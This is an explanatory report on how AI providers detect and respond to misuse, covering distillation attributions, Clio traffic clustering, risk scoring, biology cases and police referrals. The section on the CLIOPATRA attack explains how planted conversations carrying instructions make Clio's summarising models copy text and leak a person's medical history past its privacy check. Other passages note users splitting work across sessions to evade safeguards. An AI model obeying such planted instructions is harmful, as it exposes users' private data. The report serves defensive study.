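Linking accounts doesn't help when the developer collecting conversations has no accounts to find. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The conversations came from users of third-party apps and routing services, which recorded and sold them. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect conversations for training.

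### How far outsiders can check the attribution

Anthropic made all these attributions itself. It describes its evidence in general terms, but outsiders can't check the payment records or request details against the people they supposedly identify. Anthropic also competes with the firms it names, and in February it used the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. This doesn't make the accusations false. Shared payments and synchronised traffic are good evidence that someone coordinated the accounts, but identifying the company responsible depends more heavily on records that only Anthropic has.

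The firms have said little in reply. Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond in February. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named three months later. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

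The Chinese government responded in September. Its foreign ministry accused Anthropic of distorting the facts and smearing China, according to Now財經台's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry, responding to a separate accusation by three US agencies, called the claims groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry is right about the technique, but that doesn't answer the allegation about fake accounts and stolen cards.

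On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory naming six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's report. The overlap is some corroboration, but it's unclear how much, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied partly on them.

The advisory called distillation the core of these companies' model development, which is more than Anthropic's account evidence can support. An Bo, who heads an AI department at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, disputed the advisory's claim in an interview with 冯 (2026), in *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据*. Public evidence, An argued, showed the companies doing original work to get more from limited computing power, whether or not they had used American models' outputs. Counts of exchanges can't settle that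 disagreement because they measure how much material a company collected, not how much its models improved.

### Shared addresses, resellers and identity checks

Linking accounts puts people at risk of losing access because of something a stranger did. Offices, universities and mobile networks often put many users behind one IP address, and a residential proxy may use a household's connection without the residents' knowledge. In an investigation of surveillance by Chinese security organs, Anthropic found the same commercial VPN address in two of three cases and began mapping the actors' wider networks. Such a match is a reasonable basis for investigating an account but a poor reason by itself to ban it, because the VPN's other customers would match too.

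Customers of resellers are harder to protect because closing a relay cuts off everyone who used it, including people with harmless requests. Many of these people break the provider's rules by connecting from an unsupported country, but they are not fraudsters or weapon makers. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

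Others have broken no rule. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi when Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude. A company whose API key has been stolen may lose its own service when the provider disables the key. The provider can issue that company a new key, but it has no relationship with Moonshot's customers and no easy way to warn them.

An identity check lets a wrongly suspected user keep their account. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the account holder to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had often exploited. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could build on the identity checks that banks already have to make, since a payment method can link an account to a verified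 person.

A determined group can still hire people to pass the checks or use stolen identities, as fraudsters do with banks. A check also reveals little about a stolen account if the thief has the owner complete it. The checks help the provider mainly by making each replacement account more expensive, which matters much more to someone who needs 5,000 accounts than to someone who needs one.

Identity checks also burden some honest users more than others. Most can show a passport or driving licence, though some will reasonably hesitate to give an AI company a document that connects their name to everything they have asked it. Refugees, people whose papers have expired and people whose country's documents the system doesn't recognise may be unable to pass, and an automatic ban treats them the same as fake accounts. A provider could reduce this harm by accepting other evidence, such as confirmation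 from a university or employer, or by letting unverified users keep access to less capable models.

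## Finding kinds of misuse that nobody listed in advance

An investigator can trace a fraud ring from one bad account, but first has to find that account. A classifier will flag it only if the developers foresaw that type of misuse. To find unforeseen types, a provider can summarise a large sample of its traffic, group the summaries by subject and have people look through the groups for misuse.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this. (Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026.)

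### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose a member of the invented fraud ring writes: "I'm Kevin from Doyle Roofing in Lancaster. Write Margaret Ashby an invoice for £3,200 of emergency roof repairs and say she has to pay today."

Clio first extracts attributes of the conversation, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. A program counts the messages, and a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers questions such as what language the conversation is in and what the user wants. The model is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details. For the invoice, it might omit Kevin, Margaret and Lancaster and write, "The user asked for an invoice for emergency roof repairs that demands payment the same day."

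Another model turns that sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so the invoice's list is close to those of other urgent repair bills even if the sentences share few words.

Clio then groups the embeddings by k-means clustering. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres among the embeddings. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. This reduces the total squared distance

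$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert e_i - c_{a(i)}\rVert^2$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$ and $c_{a(i)}$ is the centre of its cluster. Anthropic keeps its values of $k$ secret, because an attacker could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart. The invoice's cluster might be titled "Write urgent invoices for home repairs".

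To protect privacy, Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model rates each remaining description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (no identifying details), and Clio removes those that contain private information. The invoice cluster would score 5. Finally, Clio sorts the clusters, which can number in the thousands, into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

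Whether the analyst notices the scam depends on the question asked at the start. Honest roofers also send urgent invoices, so asking what the user wants would probably group the ring's requests with theirs. Asking how the message pressures its reader might separate them, but someone would have to think to ask that.

### How accurate the clusters are

To test whether Clio's clusters reflect the underlying traffic, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio grouped the conversations without seeing the subjects, then assigned each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real use is harder because there is no list of correct subjects for the last step. Another limitation is that the same family of models wrote and sorted the conversations.

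Accuracy fell to 84% on 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, which are more relevant to misuse. The researchers attributed this partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material when writing and summarising the test conversations. Some of the harmful subjects also overlapped.

People also checked the stages by hand. They read 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. In a separate check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster. At that rate, a provider that banned everyone in a cluster of 1,000 conversations would be banning people over about 30 conversations that did not clearly belong there. Anthropic does not take automatic action based on clusters alone.

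For the privacy test, a model rated material from 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The rater had scored 98% on 1,237 examples, many containing invented private details, but those examples did not include instructions meant to fool it.

Clio is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, including $45 for the summaries. The hypothetical provider with 10 million exchanges a day could run Clio on all of them for about $4,900 a day, if each exchange were a separate conversation of average length.

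### What Anthropic found with it

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can also trace the results back to individual accounts. The reassuring privacy test therefore applies to Clio's research results, while the privacy of its safety results depends on limiting who can see them.

The first safety use is finding coordinated abuse. Clio revealed a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were an automated spam network and banned them. Clio also exposed accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Several of these schemes would have escaped a search for matching text. Clio found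 them using only the similar meanings of their requests, unlike the account-linking methods that rely on payment cards or network addresses.

Anthropic also runs Clio when new forms of misuse seem likely, as it did in October 2024 when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. Before that year's US elections, a model picked out conversations about American politics and Clio clustered them. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic then removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic's rules already prohibited such campaigning, as well as the spam network and the resale of access. The published cases therefore show Clio finding unexpected examples of kinds of misuse that the rules already covered.

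The third use is finding errors in existing classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but some clusters stood out:

- The classifiers wrongly flagged help with résumés, possibly because résumés contain so many personal details.
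- They wrongly flagged programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.
- They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.
- They flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

Some of the unflagged role-play may have been harmless, and Claude may have refused some of the requests. The comparison also can't reveal errors that Claude's ratings share with the classifiers.

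Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which outside researchers chose the questions. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They received clusters and counts but not the conversations themselves. Some clusters showed violations of Anthropic's rules, such as people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic sends such findings to its safeguards team. It shared most of these findings with the researchers but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards.

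Alarming cluster names need careful reading. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the prompts encourage Claude to describe harm plainly, so legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation without allowing "nothing" as an answer, it will find a fault in every one. Two runs on the same data will also produce different clusters. A suspicious cluster is worth investigating, but its size doesn't reliably measure how common the harm is.

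### An attack with planted conversations

Clio's privacy depends heavily on models following their instructions, so someone who can put other instructions into the data may be able to defeat it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this on a local copy of Clio. The attacker wants to learn one person's medical history and already knows the person's age, sex and one symptom.

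If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that ask for a diagnosis of someone with the target's details, so that k-means is likely to group them with the target's conversation. The attacker also includes instructions in the planted text for the first model to copy it unchanged and for the second to include any medical history in the cluster's description. If the target's conversation joins the other 49, the cluster is large enough and Clio releases the description. Otherwise the cluster is one conversation short and Clio drops it. The size limit is meant to protect individuals, but here it helps the attacker, because the cluster appears only if it contains a conversation the attacker didn't plant.

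The researchers wrote conversations for 100 invented patients and mixed them with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. When a copy of Clio ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker could name a disease in up to 65% of cases, and nearly all the answers were right. On Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts, the figure was 17%, and every answer was right.

The attack also succeeded less often as the number of conversations grew. With five known symptoms and Claude models, the attacker recovered 26% of the histories among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

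Across the four families of models tested, Clio's final privacy check passed all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top score. Its stated reasons were often that the descriptions contained no names and that age and sex are common details. But an attacker who already knows whom to look for can use those details to pick out one person.

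When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack was and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Before it released the pilot's data in August, it asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users, giving them two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

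The Imperial team worked from finished clusters, so its audit did not test an attack that plants conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know when a study was collecting conversations or what question it was meant to answer, and the planted text would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the researchers involved in a study, or people they know, could have this information. They add that malicious users already have enormous numbers of conversations with Claude.

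A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's sampling would usually protect one chosen person from such an attack. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from an invented total of 100 million, giving each a 1-in-400 chance of selection. The attacker would need to plant about 19,600 conversations to get 49 into the sample. That is feasible, since Alibaba's accounts sent as many exchanges in about ten minutes on their busiest day. But the target's conversation would be missing from the sample 399 times out of 400. The danger is greater when a study takes most of the conversations on a narrow subject, because it is much more likely to include the target.

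### Privacy with a mathematical guarantee

Google researchers have built an alternative that doesn't depend on a model following instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, $M$ a procedure that involves some randomness, and $S$ any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

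$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Apart from that allowance, adding one conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely when $\varepsilon = 0.04$, but up to about 148 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 5$.

Urania finds its cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds random noise. It also adds noise to the cluster sizes before dropping small clusters. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and passes only the most common keywords to the model that writes the description. That model is given no conversations or summaries, so instructions planted in a conversation cannot reach it.

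The noise that protects people's privacy also hides topics. Liu and colleagues measured how many topics from a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the privacy parameters for Urania's four private steps.

| Privacy setting | Total $\varepsilon$ | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low | 17 | 72.3% |
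| Low | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 8 | 27.1% |
| High | 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high setting. The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private version put the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

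This is a serious drawback for finding new misuse. At the high setting, the noise in each keyword count has a standard deviation of about 7, so a word that only three conversations share can't be distinguished from the noise. The list may also have no suitable word for a new scam.

Larger datasets make strong privacy more practical. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images. They kept $\varepsilon$ at or below 0.04 and still obtained about 800 clusters. But they wanted to describe common uses, so they discarded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations and any conversation that fit none of their categories. The discarded material could easily include unforeseen misuse.

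*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google method meant to recover some of what the noise removes. Private methods that discover categories in the data can miss infrequent ones, so this method has a model suggest extra categories from its general knowledge. This should help with categories that a model can guess, but less with misuse that nobody has thought of.

Urania resisted the planted conversations better than Clio. With Claude models, the attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to 48% at $\varepsilon = 25$ and 65% at $\varepsilon = 50$, even though both values give very weak guarantees. However, the guarantee covers a single conversation, so a person who discusses the same illness in ten conversations gets less protection. (Kairouz worked on the attack as well as on Urania and SHIP.)

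Differential privacy is better suited to publishing statistics than to investigating misuse. An investigator who finds a suspicious cluster needs to know which accounts are in it, and the noise that differential privacy adds is meant to hide that. A provider could publish private statistics and keep a separate, restricted system for investigations, but users whose data is in the restricted system would not have the privacy guarantee there.

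### Misuse that never forms a cluster

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Removing the minimum cluster size for safety work only partly solves this, because one request about a biological weapon may still be grouped with a hundred ordinary questions about microbiology, under a title that describes the ordinary questions.

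Random sampling misses even more. The hypothetical provider has 100 harmful exchanges among 10 million a day, so a sample of 100,000 would contain one on average. If each of the fraud ring's forty accounts had one exchange that day, the sample would most likely contain none of those forty exchanges. The provider could instead summarise every conversation, or first select conversations on a risky subject, as Anthropic did before the elections. Selecting by subject makes rare misuse easier to see, but only within subjects that someone already considers risky.

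Some traffic is never sampled. The published Clio results cover free and individual paid accounts on Claude.ai but leave out business customers, including everyone who uses the API. Anthropic's safety runs add some API traffic but exclude certain accounts, such as trusted organisations with zero data retention. The 2026 pilot also left out business and API customers. Its sample of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, included only people who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models, and someone planning a crime can decline. A fraud operation that used Claude through the API would not appear in any of these published results, however large it was.

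## Investigating a flagged account and deciding what to do

Starting from a flag or a suspicious cluster, an investigator has to find out what the user was doing and choose a response. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides this work into six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

### From flag to outcome

Investigation begins with triage, or deciding which flags need a person's attention and how soon. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for possible violence. An automated system flags an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, find a violation or pass the case on. Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, assessing the danger against structured criteria.

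A reviewer who sees only the fraud ring's roof-repair invoice should dismiss it. But if a search has already linked the account to the rest of the ring, the reviewer should pass the whole group to an investigator. It may be best to leave the accounts open for the day or so the investigation takes, because banning one would warn the others, though the ring's victim might pay the bill in the meantime.

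The investigator then tries to work out who is behind the accounts, often from indirect evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who drafted emails for a Hong Kong consulting company. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China because they wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used there and mostly worked mainland office hours. Some scam workers in Cambodia stated their occupation directly, giving it as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

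Attribution can also make a case look less serious. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work, and Anthropic concluded that the group was a small freelance team, not a state body. The company banned every account it could link to the people involved in its weapons cases, presumably including those eight.

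The provider can choose among several responses, or combine them:

| Response | When it fits | What happens if the provider is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The user may have broken a rule carelessly | The user gets an unpleasant email |
| Blocking a request | The request is dangerous, but the user's aim is unclear | The user loses one answer |
| Ban | The violation is clear and serious | The user loses the account unless an appeal succeeds |
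| Notice to other firms | The operation also uses their services | Other firms may suspect a harmless customer |
| Referral to police | Someone appears to be in danger | Officers may visit a harmless person |

A ban works best against people who still need the model. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work across sessions to hide its purpose. The group had test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, since the group was asking Claude why within hours. By the time of the ban, the group had already built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude.

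A provider can notify other firms that are able to act against parts of an operation it can't reach itself. After investigating the dating-app studio, Anthropic gave Apple and Google the identities under which the studio published its apps, and made the studio's web domains public so that anyone could block them.

The last step is to improve the safeguards. Anthropic says it used its weapons cases to do this, and it recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Confirmed cases make good training examples, but they include only misuse that someone found, so a classifier trained only on them will mostly get better at catching similar misuse.

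### An operation that one provider could barely see

An operation may use a single model for only a small part of its work, as one case in OpenAI's February report shows. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents and stirring up online anger about the cost of living. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

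OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag named in the status report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, alongside memes that OpenAI's models did not appear to have made. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, activity on more than 300 foreign platforms, and experiments with Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on local machines. OpenAI could match some of the user's claims to public posts but could not confirm all of them.

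The campaign against Takaichi seems to have had little effect. Its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Those removals probably disrupted the campaign more than OpenAI could by banning the user.

OpenAI learned a great deal from the account. If it had banned the user after the model refused the request in mid-October, it would not have received the status report. Leaving a suspicious account open can therefore help an investigation, but the user may get useful answers in the meantime. Keeping the account open is easier to justify when the model is already refusing the dangerous requests.

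### Ranking cases by risk

Most investigators will have more cases than time, so they need a way to choose which to take first. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe a score that Anthropic developed for accounts involved in hacking. They applied it to 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

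The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines three factors: the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Security teams traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero, but Anthropic adds them. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that someone scores 0.8 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution, and 0 for impact because there is no known victim. Multiplying gives a risk of 0, while adding and rescaling gives 57 out of 100. Multiplying would rank a person who has just finished writing malware near the bottom, although this is a good time to step in.

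Because the score is a sum, someone with no bad intentions can also score highly. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself. An investigator should look at that case early, but the score alone would be a poor reason for a ban. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

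Among the 832 accounts, the share with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The clearest sign of a high-risk account was lateral movement, in which an attacker who has broken into one computer moves to others on the same network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Most people used Claude earlier in an attack, and 69% used it to help develop tools such as malware.

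Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between the two, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the other parts. The number of techniques was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The highest-scoring case, a state-sponsored spying campaign from 2025, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out most stages of the attack without them.

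These results suggest that an investigator should prioritize someone working inside a victim's network over someone who merely seems skilled. But the evidence is weaker than the number of accounts implies, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, and all of them belonged to people whom Anthropic had caught. The most skilled attackers are the most likely to be missing from the sample. A narrower range of skill usually lowers any correlation with skill, so skill may matter more among attackers as a whole than these results suggest.

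The grading is also hard to check. The score draws partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, and Guru and colleagues do not explain whether a person or a model graded each user's skill. If Claude did the grading, mistakes in its summaries could have affected both the skill grade and the rest of the score. The finding about lateral movement is partly circular, because the scoring method gives it one of the highest risk weights.

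Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. For it to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching medium-and-higher-risk users relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement in half a year, but not impossible for a company that was adding new classifiers. The techniques changed in the same direction as the scores, with searching for accounts on a victim's system becoming 8.9% more common and developing tools 12% less common. This makes a real shift more plausible, but better detection could have affected these figures too.

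### When the text cannot settle intent

Hackers who steal passwords from a hospital leave little doubt about what they are doing. Biology is harder, because the same experiment can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five biology cases, all involving users who got around its ban on access from certain countries:

| Research | Peaceful use | Reason for concern | Did the classifier stop it? |
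|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A military institute would do the work | It blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Recognising a dangerous natural strain early | The work could create such a strain | It kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
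| Finding the genes orthopoxviruses use to evade immunity | Weakening a virus | The same knowledge could strengthen one | No |
| Designing molecules from animal venoms | Painkillers | Some designs could paralyse | Largely not |
| Redesigning toxins | Medicines | The researcher wanted vague descriptions in progress reports | Largely not |

In the chikungunya case, the institution worried Anthropic as much as the biology did. The application described civilian researchers, but they were to work at a military institute. Later documents described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains, so a reviewer who saw only those documents might have found nothing to flag.

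The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks and seemed to have access to real virus samples. Anthropic judged that the older models gave mostly clerical help. By contrast, the reseller's customer used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft the whole orthopoxvirus application. The classifier allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus.

Anthropic does not allege that any of these scientists meant harm. It points out that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work, as happened in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, where thousands of people worked on biological weapons and most thought their research was basic or defensive. A classifier reading a scientist's messages can't identify a purpose that the scientist doesn't know.

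Anthropic also did not have to decide what the venom and toxin researchers intended before banning them, because it could ban them for evading its regional restrictions. The cases therefore give little guidance on how Anthropic would treat someone doing the same research in a supported country.

A classifier strict enough to block the paralytic agent would also block the painkiller research. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through trusted access, in which verified users get capabilities that the provider blocks for everyone else. The provider can then consider who the user is, where they work and who supervises them. Anthropic already does something similar in computer security, where verified defenders can use Claude for work that safeguards would otherwise restrict.

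### Who trusted access leaves out

Verifying a scientist's employer is much easier than verifying the scientist's intentions. Several of the people in Anthropic's cases apparently had real jobs at real institutions, so they would have passed a check on credentials alone. Trusted access depends on the provider deciding which institutions to trust, and that decision will exclude people who have done nothing wrong.

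Country restrictions affect the most people. Most of the state-linked research Anthropic found was ordinary civilian science, and a graduate student at a state institution can't do much about the institution's ties to the army. Chikungunya also spreads naturally, and a public health laboratory responding to an outbreak may be in a country the provider does not serve.

Within supported countries, a large university can presumably handle an application more easily than a two-person start-up or an independent researcher. A biologist between jobs may know as much as before but have no employer to vouch for them. People can also reasonably object to a private company deciding who may use a powerful scientific tool, particularly if it doesn't publish its criteria or explain its refusals.

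These objections favour a narrower gate over no gate. A provider could require verification only for the most dangerous topics, accept a recognised sponsor in place of an employer, and let an outside body hear appeals. It would also need to keep monitoring the people it admits, since someone can steal a verified account, or an approved user can change their plans.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting and referral to police

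On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

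O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was then the test for a referral. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but leadership decided against it. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

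Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that the company failed to warn the police. Nobody can be sure that a warning would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the attacker's home several times over her mental health, and had seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. US prosecutors allege that she discussed her preparations with another person from November 2025, five months after the ban. But the police reportedly returned the guns only about a month before the shooting, and a report from OpenAI might have affected that decision.

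The case also shows that requiring imminence can exclude someone who is serious about an attack, because an attack eight months away is not imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

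O'Leary dated the work with experts to several months before the letter, so part of the change may have preceded the shooting. A new threshold doesn't affect old cases unless somebody reviews them again, so a provider that loosens its criteria should recheck its recent bans for violence, starting with those that reviewers found hardest to decide.

OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. In October it announced further restrictions. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations fixated on violence and will withhold practical weapons details from teenagers, even those who show no violent intent.

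OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in three months, or more than two a day. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. Readers also need to know how many cases reviewers considered and what the police found. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a good place for those figures. Anthropic has disclosed less about its practice. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two Anthropic referrals to police in six weeks and reports no published threshold for either.

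### Whether providers should refer more people

A case in Florida shows how a referral can help. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), relaying a report in *USA Today*, describes a 25-year-old who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff. Officers checked on the woman, who had also saved many threatening messages. They arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

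That referral identified a victim and a deadline, and the police could check it against her evidence. However, the file contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so the officers could not see whether the model had calmed him down or encouraged him.

Many other cases will be less clear, because people write violent fiction, describe intrusive thoughts and say things in anger that they don't mean. Futurism reports two objections to involving the police. Someone could impersonate an enemy and make threats to ChatGPT, hoping that armed officers will raid the enemy's home. Officers without suitable training could also make a mental health crisis worse. According to Edelson, OpenAI has argued that unannounced police visits can distress young people. If users expect a chatbot to report them, some who need help may stop talking about violent thoughts.

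A looser threshold for referrals generally adds weaker cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider refers 1,000 people a year, ten of whom are planning an attack. It then loosens its threshold and refers 5,000, including twelve who are planning one. The extra 4,000 referrals reach two more attackers and 3,998 other people. Preventing two mass shootings could easily justify 3,998 short conversations with a trained crisis worker, but 3,998 visits by armed officers would be much harder to justify.

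Whom the provider calls therefore matters as much as the threshold for calling. OpenAI can already notify parents with linked accounts when it detects signs of acute distress in a teenager, and in April it announced a similar feature for adults. For a threat against a named person, the police are still the obvious choice. For vaguer cases, a local crisis team would often be better, if there is one and the provider knows where the user lives.

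The police can also ask the provider for a user's data. OpenAI (2025) says it will disclose user data to government agencies in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious physical injury.

### What the law requires providers to report

Most referrals are voluntary. The new AI safety laws do require some providers to report incidents, but mainly after serious harm has occurred:

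| Rule | Deadline | Misuse by users that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Catastrophes involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through certain routes such as expert help with a biological weapon |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | 72 hours | Catastrophes, under a similar definition |
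| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Misuse that leads directly or indirectly to serious harm, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure |

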